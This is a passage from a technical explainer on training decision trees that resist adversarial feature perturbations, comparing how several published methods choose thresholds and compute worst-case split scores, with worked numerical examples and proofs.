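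The ambiguity set also differs from the conflicting pairs that limit any model's adversarial accuracy, because those pairs do not depend on a threshold. The ten-point example has no conflicting pairs at ε = 0.1, even though four of its points are ambiguous at η = 0.50.

In distributionally robust optimisation, an "ambiguity set" is a set of probability distributions, often all those close to the distribution of the training data. The learner minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. This set describes what the opponent may choose, so it corresponds to the uncertainty set in robust tree training. A modeller normally specifies the set of distributions before training, whereas a tree's ambiguity set changes with every candidate threshold.

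### How the set changes along a feature

In ordinary training, it is enough to try one threshold in each gap between neighbouring values. This is not enough when points can move, because the ambiguity set can change within a gap. As the threshold η increases, a point with value x joins the set once η passes x − ε and leaves it once η passes x + ε, and both changes can happen in gaps between other points.

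Thresholds between G, at 0.55, and H, at 0.70, fall into five cases. The last column applies when the left leaf predicts class 0 and the right leaf predicts class 1.

| Threshold | Ambiguity set | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.55, up to 0.58 | E, F, G | 0.7 |
| Above 0.58, up to 0.60 | F, G | 0.8 |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.62 | F, G, H | 0.7 |
| Above 0.62, up to 0.65 | G, H | 0.7 |
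| Above 0.65, up to 0.70 | H | 0.7 |

The midpoint of this gap is 0.625, which falls in the fourth row. The threshold 0.59 is not a midpoint of any two neighbouring values, so a learner that tries only midpoints will miss it. No midpoint on feature 1 gives a stump with an adversarial accuracy above 0.7. The threshold with the smallest ambiguity set is not always the best. In the table, only H can cross a threshold of 0.68, but F and G are always misclassified.

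Three methods choose their candidates differently. In the table, n is the number of points at the node.

| Method | Candidates | Maximum per feature | Number on feature 1 | Finds the case where only F and G can cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Midpoints between neighbouring values | n − 1 | 9 | No |
| GROOT | x − l, x and x + h | 3n | 20 | Yes |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | x − ε − ν and x + ε + ν | 2n | 20 | Yes |

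GROOT would have 30 candidate thresholds on feature 1, but some coincide. Vos and Verwer give the example of a point at 3.3 that can move by 0.2, for which GROOT scores thresholds at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5. If every point may move, the threshold at 3.3 adds nothing to an exact worst-case calculation, because the point can cross a threshold just below or just above 3.3. The threshold at 3.3 does matter if GROOT's parameter ρ is below 1, because points that do not move stay on their original side, and this point's original side changes when the threshold passes 3.3.

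The list used by Andriushchenko and Hein skips only cases that are no better for the learner than those it includes. On feature 1, it contains no threshold between 0.45 and 0.55, where D, E, F and G are all ambiguous. Just below 0.45, G is a certain-right point and the other three are still ambiguous, so the attacker has fewer options and the worst case can only be the same or better. Using midpoints doesn't guarantee that the skipped cases are no better. Across feature 1, the ambiguity set takes 17 different non-empty forms, and the nine midpoints cover seven of them. Using midpoints probably does little harm at nodes with thousands of points, where neighbouring cases differ by only a few points, and more harm at small nodes deep in a tree.

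The longer lists still take little compute to process. Each point enters the ambiguity set once and leaves it once, so a learner can sort these entries and exits and update the counts as it moves along the feature. For GROOT, the sorting takes more time than the updates.

A threshold at the end of a point's range has no safety margin. In GROOT, a threshold at 0.58 keeps E on the left only if the attacker cannot exceed ε. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore choose the middle of a range of equally good thresholds. For the range in which only F and G are ambiguous, the middle is 0.59, and an attacker would need to move E or H by 0.11 to push it across. Vos and Verwer's method for optimal trees also adjusts its thresholds, first finding them at the ends of the points' ranges and then shifting them to make the margin as large as possible.

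### Gaps that no point can cross

Some gaps are wide enough to hold a threshold that no point can cross. For a gap between neighbouring values a and b, the ambiguity set is empty when a + h < η ≤ b − l. Such a threshold exists only if the gap is wider than h + l, or 2ε when both limits are ε. With ε = 0.1, the gap on feature 2 is 0.6 wide, so no point can cross a threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.70. The widest gaps on feature 1 are 0.15, which is too narrow.

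Midpoints are enough to find these gaps when the limits are equal, because the midpoint of a gap wider than 2ε is more than ε from both neighbours. They can miss gaps when the limits are unequal. Suppose two neighbouring values are 0 and 0.4, and the attacker can raise the feature by up to 0.3 but cannot lower it. The lower point can cross the midpoint of 0.2, but neither point can cross a threshold of 0.35.

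Robust training tends to move thresholds into wide gaps. Chen and colleagues observe that their robust score favours thresholds with fewer ambiguous points. They suggest this may be why some of their robust trees are also more accurate on unaltered test data, since such splits are less sensitive to random noise in the training set. However, a threshold in a wide gap is useful only if it also separates the classes reasonably well. The split on feature 2 has no ambiguous points but misclassifies C and H even without an attack.

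Where wide gaps separate the classes well, ordinary training may find them. Vos and Verwer report that natural trees did as well under attack as robust ones on two data sets, one on blood donors and one on survival after breast-cancer surgery. They attribute this to useful features whose values are more than 0.1 apart, with an ε of 0.1. However, neighbouring values have to be more than 0.2 apart for there to be a threshold between them that no training point can cross. The upper bound in their later paper suggests a different explanation for the blood-donor data. At ε = 0.1, no model can do better than always predicting the more common class, so robust training has almost nothing to improve.

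### The near-binary pixels of MNIST

MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, shows how much the result can depend on such gaps. Its pixel values run from 0 to 1, and researchers often test robustness on it with ε = 0.3, which lets the attacker change every pixel by almost a third of its range. Andriushchenko and Hein note that more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1. A pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.3, and a pixel at 1 can fall only to 0.7. Neither can cross a threshold of 0.5, so only images in which the pixel is grey can be ambiguous. With a threshold of 0.01, every image in which the pixel is 0 is ambiguous.

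The 80% is an average over all pixels, including border pixels that are 0 in almost every image and so are of little use for splits. Pixels that separate the digits well may be grey more often, so their ambiguity sets may be larger than average.

The thresholds of trained models fit this explanation. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted them for boosted trees that distinguish the digits 2 and 6. Almost all the thresholds in their robust model were between 0.3 and 0.7, while most of those in an ordinary model were very close to 0 or 1. Adding attacked images to the training data helped only partly, since many thresholds near 0 and 1 remained. On a breast-cancer data set, also with ε = 0.3, their robust model had no thresholds above 0.7.

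MNIST at ε = 0.3 is therefore a good test of whether a learner can find wide gaps, but a weak test of its robustness on data with evenly spread values, such as payment amounts. Much of the protection does not require robust optimisation, because rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before ordinary training and before each prediction would also stop the attacker from flipping any pixel that starts at 0 or 1. At ε = 0.5 the gap is no longer wider than 2ε, so this protection disappears.

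Comparisons with other kinds of models need the same caution. Andriushchenko and Hein found that their trees were competitive with neural networks trained for provable robustness. They took this as a strong sign that, at large ε, such training restricts the networks so much that they do no better than simple trees that split on individual pixels. On MNIST, the result could also be because the pixels suit thresholds unusually well. CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs, is a fairer comparison in this respect, and there the trees had stronger guarantees than two of the four networks and weaker ones than the other two.

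## The worst-case score of a split and why it is hard to compute

Once a learner has found the ambiguity set of a threshold, it has to work out what an attacker would do with the points in it. Chen and colleagues assume the worst. Their robust score is the lowest score that the attacker can cause by choosing a side for each ambiguous point. The learner looks for the feature j and threshold η that make this lowest score as high as possible:

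maximise over j and η: min over all placements of the ambiguity set of S(j, η)

This form suits information gain, where higher is better. With weighted Gini impurity, where lower is better, the attacker maximises the impurity and the learner picks the split with the lowest worst-case impurity. In both cases, the attacker tries to mix the classes on both sides of the split, which is related to causing wrong predictions but not quite the same.

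The robust score of a split is never better than its ordinary score, because the attacker may leave every point unchanged. Chen and colleagues suggest that scoring splits this way acts as regularisation, discouraging a tree from fitting chance patterns in the training data. On synthetic data sets with two features, their robust trees had simpler decision boundaries than natural trees of the same depth.

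Ordinary training finds the best split quickly because each point falls on only one side of a threshold. As the threshold rises past a point, the algorithm moves that point from the right-hand count of its class to the left-hand count and recalculates the score. In the ten-point example, nine such updates score every candidate threshold on feature 1.

An attacker can put each ambiguous point on either side of the split, so m ambiguous points have 2^m possible placements. Four points have 16 placements, and 100 points have about 10³⁰. The learner must find the worst placement again for every candidate threshold, and a node with 1,000 points and 50 features has up to 49,950 midpoints to score. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that a naive search for the best robust split takes exponential time.

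### Counting classes instead of listing placements

Chen and colleagues write the attacker's choice as an integer program with one 0-or-1 variable per ambiguous point. They call this problem "NP-hard in general", which would mean that no known method solves every case quickly, but they don't prove it. Many easy problems can also be written as integer programs, and how hard this one is depends on the score used to evaluate the split.

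With two classes, Gini impurity and information gain depend only on how many points of each class end up on each side. If the attacker moves one class-0 point to the right, the score is the same whether that point is D or E. Suppose the ambiguity set contains m₀ points of class 0 and m₁ of class 1, and the attacker puts k₀ and k₁ of them on the left. Then k₀ has m₀ + 1 possible values and k₁ has m₁ + 1, so there are at most (m₀ + 1)(m₁ + 1) different cases.

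At the natural stump's threshold of 0.50, with ε = 0.1, points D, E, F and G are ambiguous. The 16 placements reduce to nine cases, with these weighted Gini impurities:

| Class-0 points placed left (of D and E) | k₁ = 0 | k₁ = 1 | k₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₀ = 0 | 0.286 | 0.417 | 0.48 |
| k₀ = 1 | 0.167 | 0.32 | 0.417 |
| k₀ = 2 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.286 |

Without an attack, D and E are on the left, F and G are on the right, and the impurity is 0. In the worst case, all four points cross. The left side then has three points of class 0 and two of class 1, the right side has two of class 0 and three of class 1, and the impurity is 0.48. A node with five points of each class has an impurity of 0.5 before any split, so in the worst case this split reduces impurity by only 0.02.

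With 100 ambiguous points, 50 from each class, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 cases, which a computer can check quickly. The number of cases grows at most with the square of the number of ambiguous points. The NP-hardness claim therefore does not hold for Gini impurity or information gain with two classes, unless P = NP.

Counting takes longer with more classes. If 100 ambiguous points are spread evenly over ten classes, such as the ten digits, there are 11¹⁰ cases, or about 26 billion. For a fixed number of classes, the number of cases grows far more slowly than exponentially in m, but there are still too many to check at every threshold.

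### How the attacker makes a split useless

Even 2,601 cases are a lot to check at each of thousands of candidate thresholds. Chen and colleagues avoid most of these checks by using the fact that the attacker wants to make the split useless, which happens when the same fraction of each class goes left. If 40% of class 0 and 40% of class 1 go left, each side has the same mixture of classes as the whole node, so knowing which side a point is on doesn't help predict its class.

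Suppose a node holds N₀ points of class 0 and N₁ of class 1, and a split puts L₀ and L₁ of them on the left. Theorem 1 in the paper applies when a smaller fraction of class 0 than of class 1 is on the left, so that L₀/N₀ < L₁/N₁. If the attacker moves one more class-0 point from right to left, the information gain falls, provided that the move does not raise L₀/N₀ above L₁/N₁. The same holds with the classes exchanged.

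The proof treats L₀ as a continuous number and differentiates the information gain with respect to it. The derivative has the same sign as L₀/N₀ − L₁/N₁, so as L₀ increases, the gain falls while class 0's fraction is smaller and stops falling when the fractions are equal. Chen and colleagues prove the same result for Gini impurity in an appendix. They describe it as a decrease in "Gini impurity", but their formula is for the split's reduction in impurity, which the attacker wants to minimise.

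For Gini impurity, one can also write this reduction in a form that makes the attacker's aim visible. If n is the number of points at the node, and L and R are the numbers on the left and right, then

reduction in impurity = 2 · (N₀N₁ / n)² · (L₀/N₀ − L₁/N₁)² / (L · R)

The reduction is 0 when the two fractions are equal, and positive otherwise. In the worst case at 0.50, three of the five class-0 points and two of the five class-1 points are on the left, so the fractions are 0.6 and 0.4. The reduction is 2 × 6.25 × 0.04 / 25 = 0.02, which is the difference between 0.5 and 0.48. The attacker cannot make the fractions equal because it has no more points to move.

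Chen and colleagues turn this into a search that takes a number of steps proportional to m:

1. Try each possible number k₀ of ambiguous class-0 points on the left, from 0 to m₀.
2. Calculate the k₁ that would make the two fractions equal. This is usually not a whole number, so round it both up and down.
3. If either result is below 0 or above m₁, replace it with the nearest allowed value.
4. Keep the pair k₀, k₁ with the smallest difference between the two fractions.

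At 0.50, the search tries k₀ = 0, 1 and 2. Equal fractions would require k₁ = 3, 4 and 5, but only F and G are available, so the search uses k₁ = 2 each time. The fractions then differ by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The search keeps the pair with the smallest difference, k₀ = 0 and k₁ = 2, which is the correct worst case.

But the search can miss the worst case because the reduction in impurity also depends on L · R. When two placements have nearly the same difference in fractions, the attacker may do better with the one that divides the points more evenly. Suppose a node has four class-0 points and nine class-1 points. One class-1 point is certain to go left, one class-0 point is ambiguous, and the rest are certain to go right.

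| Placement of the ambiguous point | Fraction of class 0 on the left | Fraction of class 1 on the left | Difference | Weighted Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.410 |
| Left | 0.25 | 0.111 | 0.139 | 0.413 |

The search chooses the right because the difference is smaller there, but the impurity is slightly higher on the left. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is an approximation. Comparing the scores in step 4 instead of the fractions would make it exact for two classes. For any given k₀, the score gets steadily worse for the learner as k₁ approaches the value that equalises the fractions, so the worst whole-number value of k₁ is always one of the two the search already tries.

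### GROOT's constant-time formula

The search still has to run again at every threshold. In a node with n points, it can take about n steps at each of about n thresholds, so the work for one feature grows with n². Vos and Verwer replace the search with a formula that takes the same time however many points are ambiguous. Most of the work is then sorting the points, which grows with n log n. For 100,000 points, n² is 10 billion and n log₂ n is about 1.7 million.

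The formula relies on the weighted Gini impurity being concave in k₀ and k₁, when one treats them as continuous numbers. A concave function has no separate peaks, so a point at which its slope is zero in every direction is a highest point. Vos (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models*, his master's thesis, proves this by calculating the matrix of second derivatives and showing that the function never curves upwards in any direction. The highest points form a line. If c₀ and c₁ are the numbers of certain-left points in each class, this line is

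k₀ = (N₀ / N₁) · (c₁ + k₁) − c₀

Rearranged, it becomes (c₀ + k₀)/N₀ = (c₁ + k₁)/N₁, which means that the same fraction of each class goes left. Chen and colleagues use this condition.

Every point on the line is equally bad for the learner, so GROOT has to choose one. It starts from the numbers of ambiguous points that are on the left before the attack, u₀ and u₁, and takes the closest point on the line. With s = N₀/N₁ and q = s·c₁ − c₀, that point is

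k₁ = (u₁ + s·(u₀ − q)) / (1 + s²) and k₀ = s·k₁ + q

GROOT then rounds both numbers to the nearest whole number and calculates the impurity for that placement. Suppose a node has ten points of each class, and the certain-left points are two of class 0 and one of class 1. Each class also has four ambiguous points. Before the attack, three of the ambiguous points in class 0 and none in class 1 are on the left. Then s = 1 and q = −1, which gives k₁ = 2 and k₀ = 1. After the attack, three points of each class are on the left, so the split no longer separates the classes.

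Vos and Verwer argue for the closest point on the grounds that it requires moving the fewest points, but another point on the line sometimes requires fewer moves. The formula minimises the straight-line distance, whereas the number of moves is the sum of the absolute changes in k₀ and k₁. If class 0 has twice as many points as class 1, moving a class-1 point changes its class's fraction twice as much. With s = 2, q = 0, u₀ = 10 and u₁ = 0, the formula gives k₀ = 8 and k₁ = 4, which takes six moves. Moving five class-1 points alone would also reach the line. The choice of point does not affect the split's score, but it does affect which points the algorithm passes to the next nodes.

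GROOT's result is also approximate because of rounding. Vos notes in his master's thesis that the rounded placement is at most 1/√2 (about 0.71) from the chosen point on the line. This limits the error in the numbers of points but does not directly limit the error in the score, which can be larger at a small node.

### Solutions the attacker cannot reach

More seriously, the formula ignores the limits on k₀ and k₁. At 0.50 in the ten-point example, s = 1, q = −3, u₀ = 2 and u₁ = 0, so the formula gives k₁ = 2.5 and k₀ = −0.5. The attacker cannot put 2.5 class-1 points on the left when only two are ambiguous, or a negative number of class-0 points. The line does not pass through the range of possible placements.

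This happens at every split that remains useful under attack, because a split is useless if the attacker can reach the line. A learner that applied the formula without checking the limits would therefore give every candidate split an impurity close to that of the unsplit node. On feature 2 of the ten-point example, the formula gives k₀ = −1.5 and k₁ = 1.5, even though no point can cross the threshold.

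A chapter of Vos's doctoral thesis, *Decision Tree Learning* (2025), is based on the 2021 conference paper about GROOT. The chapter correctly defines the worst case with k₀ and k₁ restricted to their allowed ranges, but its pseudocode, like that in the 2020 preprint, rounds and scores the formula's solution without first restricting it to those ranges. An implementation has to add that step.

The simplest such step, often called clipping, replaces each number outside its range with the nearest allowed value. At 0.50, this turns −0.5 and 2.5 into 0 and 2, which is the correct worst case. But clipping does not always preserve the optimum. Consider a node with twelve points, six from each class:

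| Group | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain left | 2 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, on the left before the attack | 4 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, on the right before the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Certain right | 0 | 5 |

The formula gives k₀ = 1 and k₁ = 3. Only one class-1 point is ambiguous, so clipping changes k₁ to 1 and leaves k₀ at 1, which gives an impurity of 0.438. The attacker can raise the impurity to 0.481 by also moving the last ambiguous class-0 point to the right. The impurity before the split is 0.5, so clipping makes the split look more than three times as useful as it is under attack.

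In his master's thesis, Vos noticed the problem for the case where the line passes through the allowed range but the rounded solution falls outside it. He suggests using the closest point where the line crosses the edge of the range, which still takes constant time. This does not help when the line misses the range altogether, as it does in the twelve-point example and at 0.50.

In that case, Theorem 1 gives the worst placement directly. If class 0 has the larger fraction on the left in every possible placement, the attacker gains by moving each class-0 point to the right and each class-1 point to the left, so the worst case is k₀ = 0 and k₁ = m₁. If class 1 always has the larger fraction, the worst case is k₀ = m₀ and k₁ = 0. A learner can detect the first situation by checking whether c₀/N₀ > (c₁ + m₁)/N₁, and the second by checking whether (c₀ + m₀)/N₀ < c₁/N₁. The result is exact, and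 neither check takes longer when more points are ambiguous.

When neither condition holds, the attacker can make the fractions equal or nearly equal. Rounding may then produce a slightly wrong score, but at a large node this rarely affects the choice of split, because the split barely reduces the impurity. The error in the earlier 13-point example was of this kind, since both placements left the impurity within 0.016 of its value before the split.

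For 1,000 ambiguous points, 500 from each class, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Cases per threshold | Result for two classes |
|---|---|---|
| List every placement | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹ | Exact |
| Try every pair of counts | 251,001 | Exact |
| Search by Chen and colleagues | 1,002 | Approximate, or exact if it compares scores |
| GROOT's formula | 1 | Approximate, and needs a check of the limits |
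| Formula plus the two checks above | 1 | Exact whenever the attacker cannot equalise the fractions |

The problem is easier if only malicious points can move. The class-0 points don't move, so L₀ is fixed and the fractions are equal when k₁ = N₁L₀/N₀ − c₁. Vos and Verwer round this number both up and down to find the worst case. Clipping it to the allowed range is safe here because a concave function of one variable whose peak lies outside the range is highest at the end nearest the peak.

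### The best split of the ten points under attack

The worst-case impurities of the ten-point example, with both classes moving and ε = 0.1, differ greatly from the ordinary ones:

| Split | Ambiguity set | Ordinary impurity | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 0.15 | A, B | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 at 0.25 | B, C | 0.375 | 0.444 |
| Feature 1 at 0.375 | C, D | 0.286 | 0.375 |
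| Feature 1 at 0.465 | D, E, F, G | 0.167 | 0.48 |
| Feature 1 at 0.50 | D, E, F, G | 0 | 0.48 |
| Feature 1 at 0.59 | F, G | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Feature 2 at 0.50 | None | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The midpoints above 0.50 again mirror those below it. At 0.15, the attacker can push A to the right, which leaves the left side empty and the impurity at 0.5.

The natural stump's split has the best score without an attack but one of the worst under attack. The best midpoints on feature 1 are 0.375 and, by symmetry, 0.625, each with a worst-case impurity of 0.375. A learner that tries only midpoints, like the one Chen and colleagues use, therefore picks feature 2, where the worst-case impurity is 0.32.

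A learner that considers more candidate thresholds finds the better split at 0.59. There, F and G are already on the left with the five class-0 points, where they raise the impurity most, so the attacker gains nothing by moving them. The worst-case impurity therefore equals the ordinary impurity, 0.286. A threshold of 0.41 is equally good by symmetry, with D and E on the wrong side instead. Information gain leads to the same choices, with a worst-case gain of 0.396 at 0.59, 0.278 on feature 2 and 0.236 at the best midpoint on feature 1.

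The wider search does not change this stump's accuracy, because the split on feature 2 and the split at 0.59 both classify eight of the ten points correctly, with or without an attack. The split at 0.59 has lower Gini impurity because its right side contains only class-1 points, even under attack, so a deeper tree would have only one mixed group left to separate instead of two.

The robust score does not measure how well a split performs without an attack. If only class-1 points can move, the worst-case impurity at 0.50 falls from 0.48 to 0.286, because D and E stay on the left. The split at 0.59 has the same score, so a learner that used only the robust score would rank the two splits equally, even though without an attack 0.50 classifies all ten points correctly and 0.59 misclassifies two.

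### Where the problem really is hard

The counting argument fails when points of the same class affect the score differently. This happens in gradient boosting, where each point has its own slope g and curvature h. Let g_L and h_L be the sums of these values on the left, g_R and h_R the sums on the right, and g and h the sums for the whole node. XGBoost's score for a split is

S = ½ · [g_L² / (h_L + λ) + g_R² / (h_R + λ) − g² / (h + λ)] − γ

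Here λ limits the size of the leaf values and γ is a fixed penalty for adding a split. A higher S is better for the learner, so the attacker tries to minimise it, which may require finding exactly the right combination of slopes.

One can show that this is NP-hard by relating it to the subset-sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some of a given list of positive whole numbers a₁, …, a_m add up to a target T. To turn this into a split, set λ and γ to 0, give every point a curvature of 1, and choose the slopes as follows:

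| Point | Slope |
|---|---|
| One certain-left point | −T |
| m ambiguous points | a₁, a₂, …, a_m |
| One certain-right point | T − (a₁ + … + a_m) |

All the slopes add up to 0, so the last term in the square brackets disappears. If the attacker puts ambiguous points with a total slope of A on the left, the left side has a total of A − T and the right side has T − A. The score is then

S = ½ · (A − T)² · (1/L + 1/R)

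where L and R are the numbers of points on each side, which are never 0. The score cannot be negative, and it is 0 only if A = T. The minimum score is therefore 0 exactly when some of the numbers add up to T. A fast method for finding the worst placement would also solve every subset-sum problem quickly.

For example, suppose the ambiguous slopes are 3, 5 and 8. With T = 11, the attacker puts 3 and 8 on the left and reduces the score to 0. With T = 12, no combination adds up to 12. The closest totals are 11 and 13, and the lowest score is about 0.417.

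These slopes can occur in practice. With squared-error loss (half the squared difference between the prediction and the true value), every point has a curvature of 1, and if the current prediction is 0, each point's slope is minus its true value. A regression problem with suitable values therefore produces this split in the first tree. Chen and colleagues intend their framework for any score, including this one, so their claim that the problem is NP-hard in general is correct. The claim does not apply to the two-class scores for which they also develop an approximation.

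The result is a statement about worst cases, and it has limits:

- It requires slopes with many different values. With logistic loss and a common starting prediction, all points of the same class have the same slope and curvature in the first tree, so counting still works. The slopes become more varied as later trees give the points different predictions.
- It requires precise numbers. If every curvature is 1 and the slopes are multiples of 0.001 between −1 and 1, a learner can keep a table of which totals the attacker can reach with each number of points. For 1,000 ambiguous points this table has about 2 billion entries, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but still too many to fill in at every threshold.

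### Four placements for gradient boosting

Because boosting often involves large data sets and many trees, Chen and colleagues use a much rougher approximation for XGBoost. At each threshold, they calculate the score for only four placements and take the lowest:

- Every ambiguous point stays on its original side.
- All ambiguous points go right.
- All ambiguous points go left.
- All ambiguous points switch sides.

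This takes constant time with running totals for the certain and ambiguous points on each side. It works well when the threshold separates the classes cleanly, because switching the ambiguous points to the other side then mixes the classes as much as possible. In the first boosted tree for the ten-point example, with logistic loss and no regularisation, the natural split has a score of 5 without an attack. The score falls to 0.2, the true minimum, when D, E, F and G all switch sides.

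The approximation can fail badly when the ambiguous points on each side are already mixed. Take ten points with a curvature of 1 and no regularisation:

| Group | Slopes |
|---|---|
| Certain left | +1, +1, +1 |
| Ambiguous, on the left before the attack | +1, −1 |
| Ambiguous, on the right before the attack | +1, −1 |
| Certain right | −1, −1, −1 |

On each side, the two ambiguous slopes cancel out. Moving both together, or swapping them for the pair on the other side, leaves a total slope of 3 on the left and −3 on the right. Only the numbers of points change:

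| Placement | Left: total slope, points | Right: total slope, points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 3, 5 | −3, 5 | 1.8 |
| All ambiguous points right | 3, 3 | −3, 7 | 2.143 |
| All ambiguous points left | 3, 7 | −3, 3 | 2.143 |
| All ambiguous points switch sides | 3, 5 | −3, 5 | 1.8 |
| Both −1 points left, both +1 points right | 1, 5 | −1, 5 | 0.2 |

The attacker can reduce the score to 0.2 by moving only two points, exchanging the +1 on the left for the −1 on the right. Yet the four placements give a robust score of 1.8, as if the attacker could do no harm. If each side had two ambiguous points of each kind instead of one, the attacker could reduce the score to 0, while the four placements would still give about 1.29.

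This failure does not come from NP-hardness, because the example has only two different slopes and a learner could find the true minimum by checking nine pairs of counts. Adding two more placements would also be enough here, one with all the positive slopes on the left and all the negative ones on the right, and one with the reverse. Checking them would still take constant time, since a learner could keep separate running totals for positive and negative slopes.

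Because the approximation considers only some of the attacker's options, it can overestimate the robust score but never underestimate it. A learner may therefore choose the less robust of two splits. In the example, it would choose the split with an apparent score of 1.8 over another with a true worst-case score of 1, even though the attacker can reduce the first split's score to 0.2.

Andriushchenko and Hein object that the approximation comes "without any guarantees". Chen and colleagues defend it because their boosted models were harder to attack than ordinary ones in their experiments. Such results show that the four placements are often good enough to help training choose safer thresholds. The score for an individual split may still be inaccurate, so a finished model needs a separate check of its robustness.

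## Whether leaf predictions are fixed before or after the attack

The robust score rates a split after the attacker has placed the ambiguous points. A split predicts nothing until its two leaves have predictions, however, and Gini impurity hides the step that chooses them. Suppose a leaf holds n₀ points of class 0 and n₁ of class 1, and predicts a probability p of class 1. Under squared loss, each point costs (y − p)², so the leaf costs n₀p² + n₁(1 − p)². The best p is the share of class 1, and the cost is then

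n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)

If each leaf predicts the best value for the points that end up in it, a leaf's total squared loss is half its Gini impurity times its number of points. Splitting a node of n points with weighted impurity S therefore gives a total squared loss of nS/2. Information gain corresponds to logarithmic loss in the same way, and XGBoost's score corresponds to its local approximation of the loss.

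The robust score applies these formulas to the points after the attacker has placed them, so it lets the leaf predictions adapt to the attack. In a deployed tree, the predictions are already fixed, and the attacker can read them before choosing a side for each point.

### The two orders as formulas

For a given feature j and threshold η, let a and b be the predictions of the left and right leaves, P a placement of the ambiguous points, and F(P, a, b) the total loss. The robust score corresponds to the attack-first loss:

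V_attack-first = max over P of [min over a, b of F(P, a, b)]

In deployment, the learner has to choose a and b before the attacker chooses P. The best it can do is the smallest robust loss:

V_robust = min over a, b of [max over P of F(P, a, b)]

The second value is never smaller than the first. For any placement P and any predictions a and b,

min over a′, b′ of F(P, a′, b′) ≤ F(P, a, b) ≤ max over P′ of F(P′, a, b)

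The left-hand side is therefore at most the right-hand side for every P, a and b. Choosing the P that maximises the left-hand side and the a and b that minimise the right-hand side gives V_attack-first ≤ V_robust. A learner using either value then picks the feature and threshold that minimise it.

The names of these problems can be confusing because they depend on whether the objective is a score or a loss. Chen and colleagues call theirs a max-min problem, since the learner maximises a score that the attacker minimises. If the objective is a loss, the learner minimises it over splits, the attacker maximises it over placements, and the learner then minimises it again over leaf predictions. The two orders differ in whether the learner chooses the leaf predictions before or after the attack.

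### Three points for which the order matters

Suppose a node has one class-0 point that is certain to go left, one class-0 point that is certain to go right, and one ambiguous class-1 point.

If the attacker moves first and sends the ambiguous point left, the left leaf holds one point of each class. It predicts 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The right leaf holds only a class-0 point, so it predicts 0 and has zero loss. Sending the point right gives the same total by symmetry, so the attack-first loss is 0.5.

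If the predictions come first, the total loss is

a² + b² + max{(1 − a)², (1 − b)²}

The best predictions are equal because the expression is convex and symmetric in a and b. With a = b = t, the loss is 2t² + (1 − t)², which is lowest at t = 1/3. The smallest robust loss is therefore 2/9 + 4/9 = 2/3.

A learner that kept the predictions from the attack-first calculation would do much worse. With predictions of 0.5 on the left and 0 on the right, the attacker sends the class-1 point right, where its loss is 1, and the total loss rises to 1.25.

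### The objection to attacking first

Andriushchenko and Hein note in a footnote that "a min-max problem is not the same as a max-min problem". They do not name a target there, and in their introduction they even describe the objective of Chen and colleagues as a min-max loss. Calzavara and colleagues directly criticise Chen and colleagues for first evaluating a few attacks and only then finding the leaf predictions. They argue that the worst attack and the best predictions depend on each other.

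In the game, the predictions are fixed before the attack. The footnote is easy to misread on this point because Andriushchenko and Hein attach it to the statement that one has to solve the attacker's problem before optimising the stump. That statement describes the order of the calculation, in which the learner first works out the worst attack as a function of a and b, and then minimises that function.

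### How fixed predictions simplify the attack

Once a and b are fixed, each ambiguous point goes to the leaf where its own loss is larger, whatever the other points do. TREANT therefore scores a split with the following loss, where ℓ is the loss of a single point:

F_robust(a, b) = Σ ℓ(a, y) over certain-left points + Σ ℓ(b, y) over certain-right points + Σ max{ℓ(a, y), ℓ(b, y)} over ambiguous points

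With m ambiguous points, this takes m comparisons instead of a search through 2^m placements. The result is exact for the given a and b, both for classification with any number of classes and for regression.

Andriushchenko and Hein simplify the attack further for two classes, which they code as −1 and 1. Their stump outputs a on the left and a + w on the right, and the loss falls as y times the output rises. The attacker therefore wants y times the output to be as low as possible. Leaving aside the contribution of any earlier trees, the lowest value for each kind of point is:

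| Point | Lowest value of y times the output |
|---|---|
| Certain left | y·a |
| Certain right | y·a + y·w |
| Ambiguous, with y·w < 0 | y·a + y·w, by going right |
| Ambiguous, with y·w ≥ 0 | y·a, by going left |

The attacker's placement of the ambiguous points depends only on the sign of w. If w is positive, the right leaf favours class 1 more than the left leaf does, so the attacker sends the ambiguous class-1 points left and the other ambiguous points right. If w is negative, the attacker does the reverse. The learner therefore has to consider only these two placements, however many points are ambiguous.

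### Convexity, and the loss of a simple formula

The learner still has to find the best a and b. This is manageable because F_robust is convex in the two predictions whenever ℓ is convex in the prediction, as squared and logarithmic loss are. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a numerical solver cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local minimum.

The only part that needs proof is the maximum. Let f and g be convex functions of u = (a, b), and let M(u) be the larger of f(u) and g(u). Take two pairs of predictions u and v and a number t between 0 and 1. At the point tu + (1 − t)v, M equals either f or g. Suppose it equals f. Then

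M(tu + (1 − t)v) = f(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t·f(u) + (1 − t)·f(v) ≤ t·M(u) + (1 − t)·M(v)

The same argument works if M equals g, so M is convex. The total loss is a sum of one such maximum for each ambiguous point and a convex loss for each certain point, so it is convex too. The proof holds for a fixed threshold η. The loss is not convex in η, so the learner still has to try the thresholds one by one.

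In ordinary training, the best prediction under squared loss is the average label of the leaf's points, which the learner can compute from running totals. This shortcut fails under the maximum because changing a can change which points the attacker sends right, and therefore which b is best. For every candidate split, TREANT runs a general-purpose solver, SciPy's sequential least-squares method. Andriushchenko and Hein alternate between a and w, improving one while holding the other fixed. For a general loss they find each value by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the minimum. For the exponential loss used in their experiments, the updates for trees have closed formulas, but the learner still has to repeat them until the values settle.

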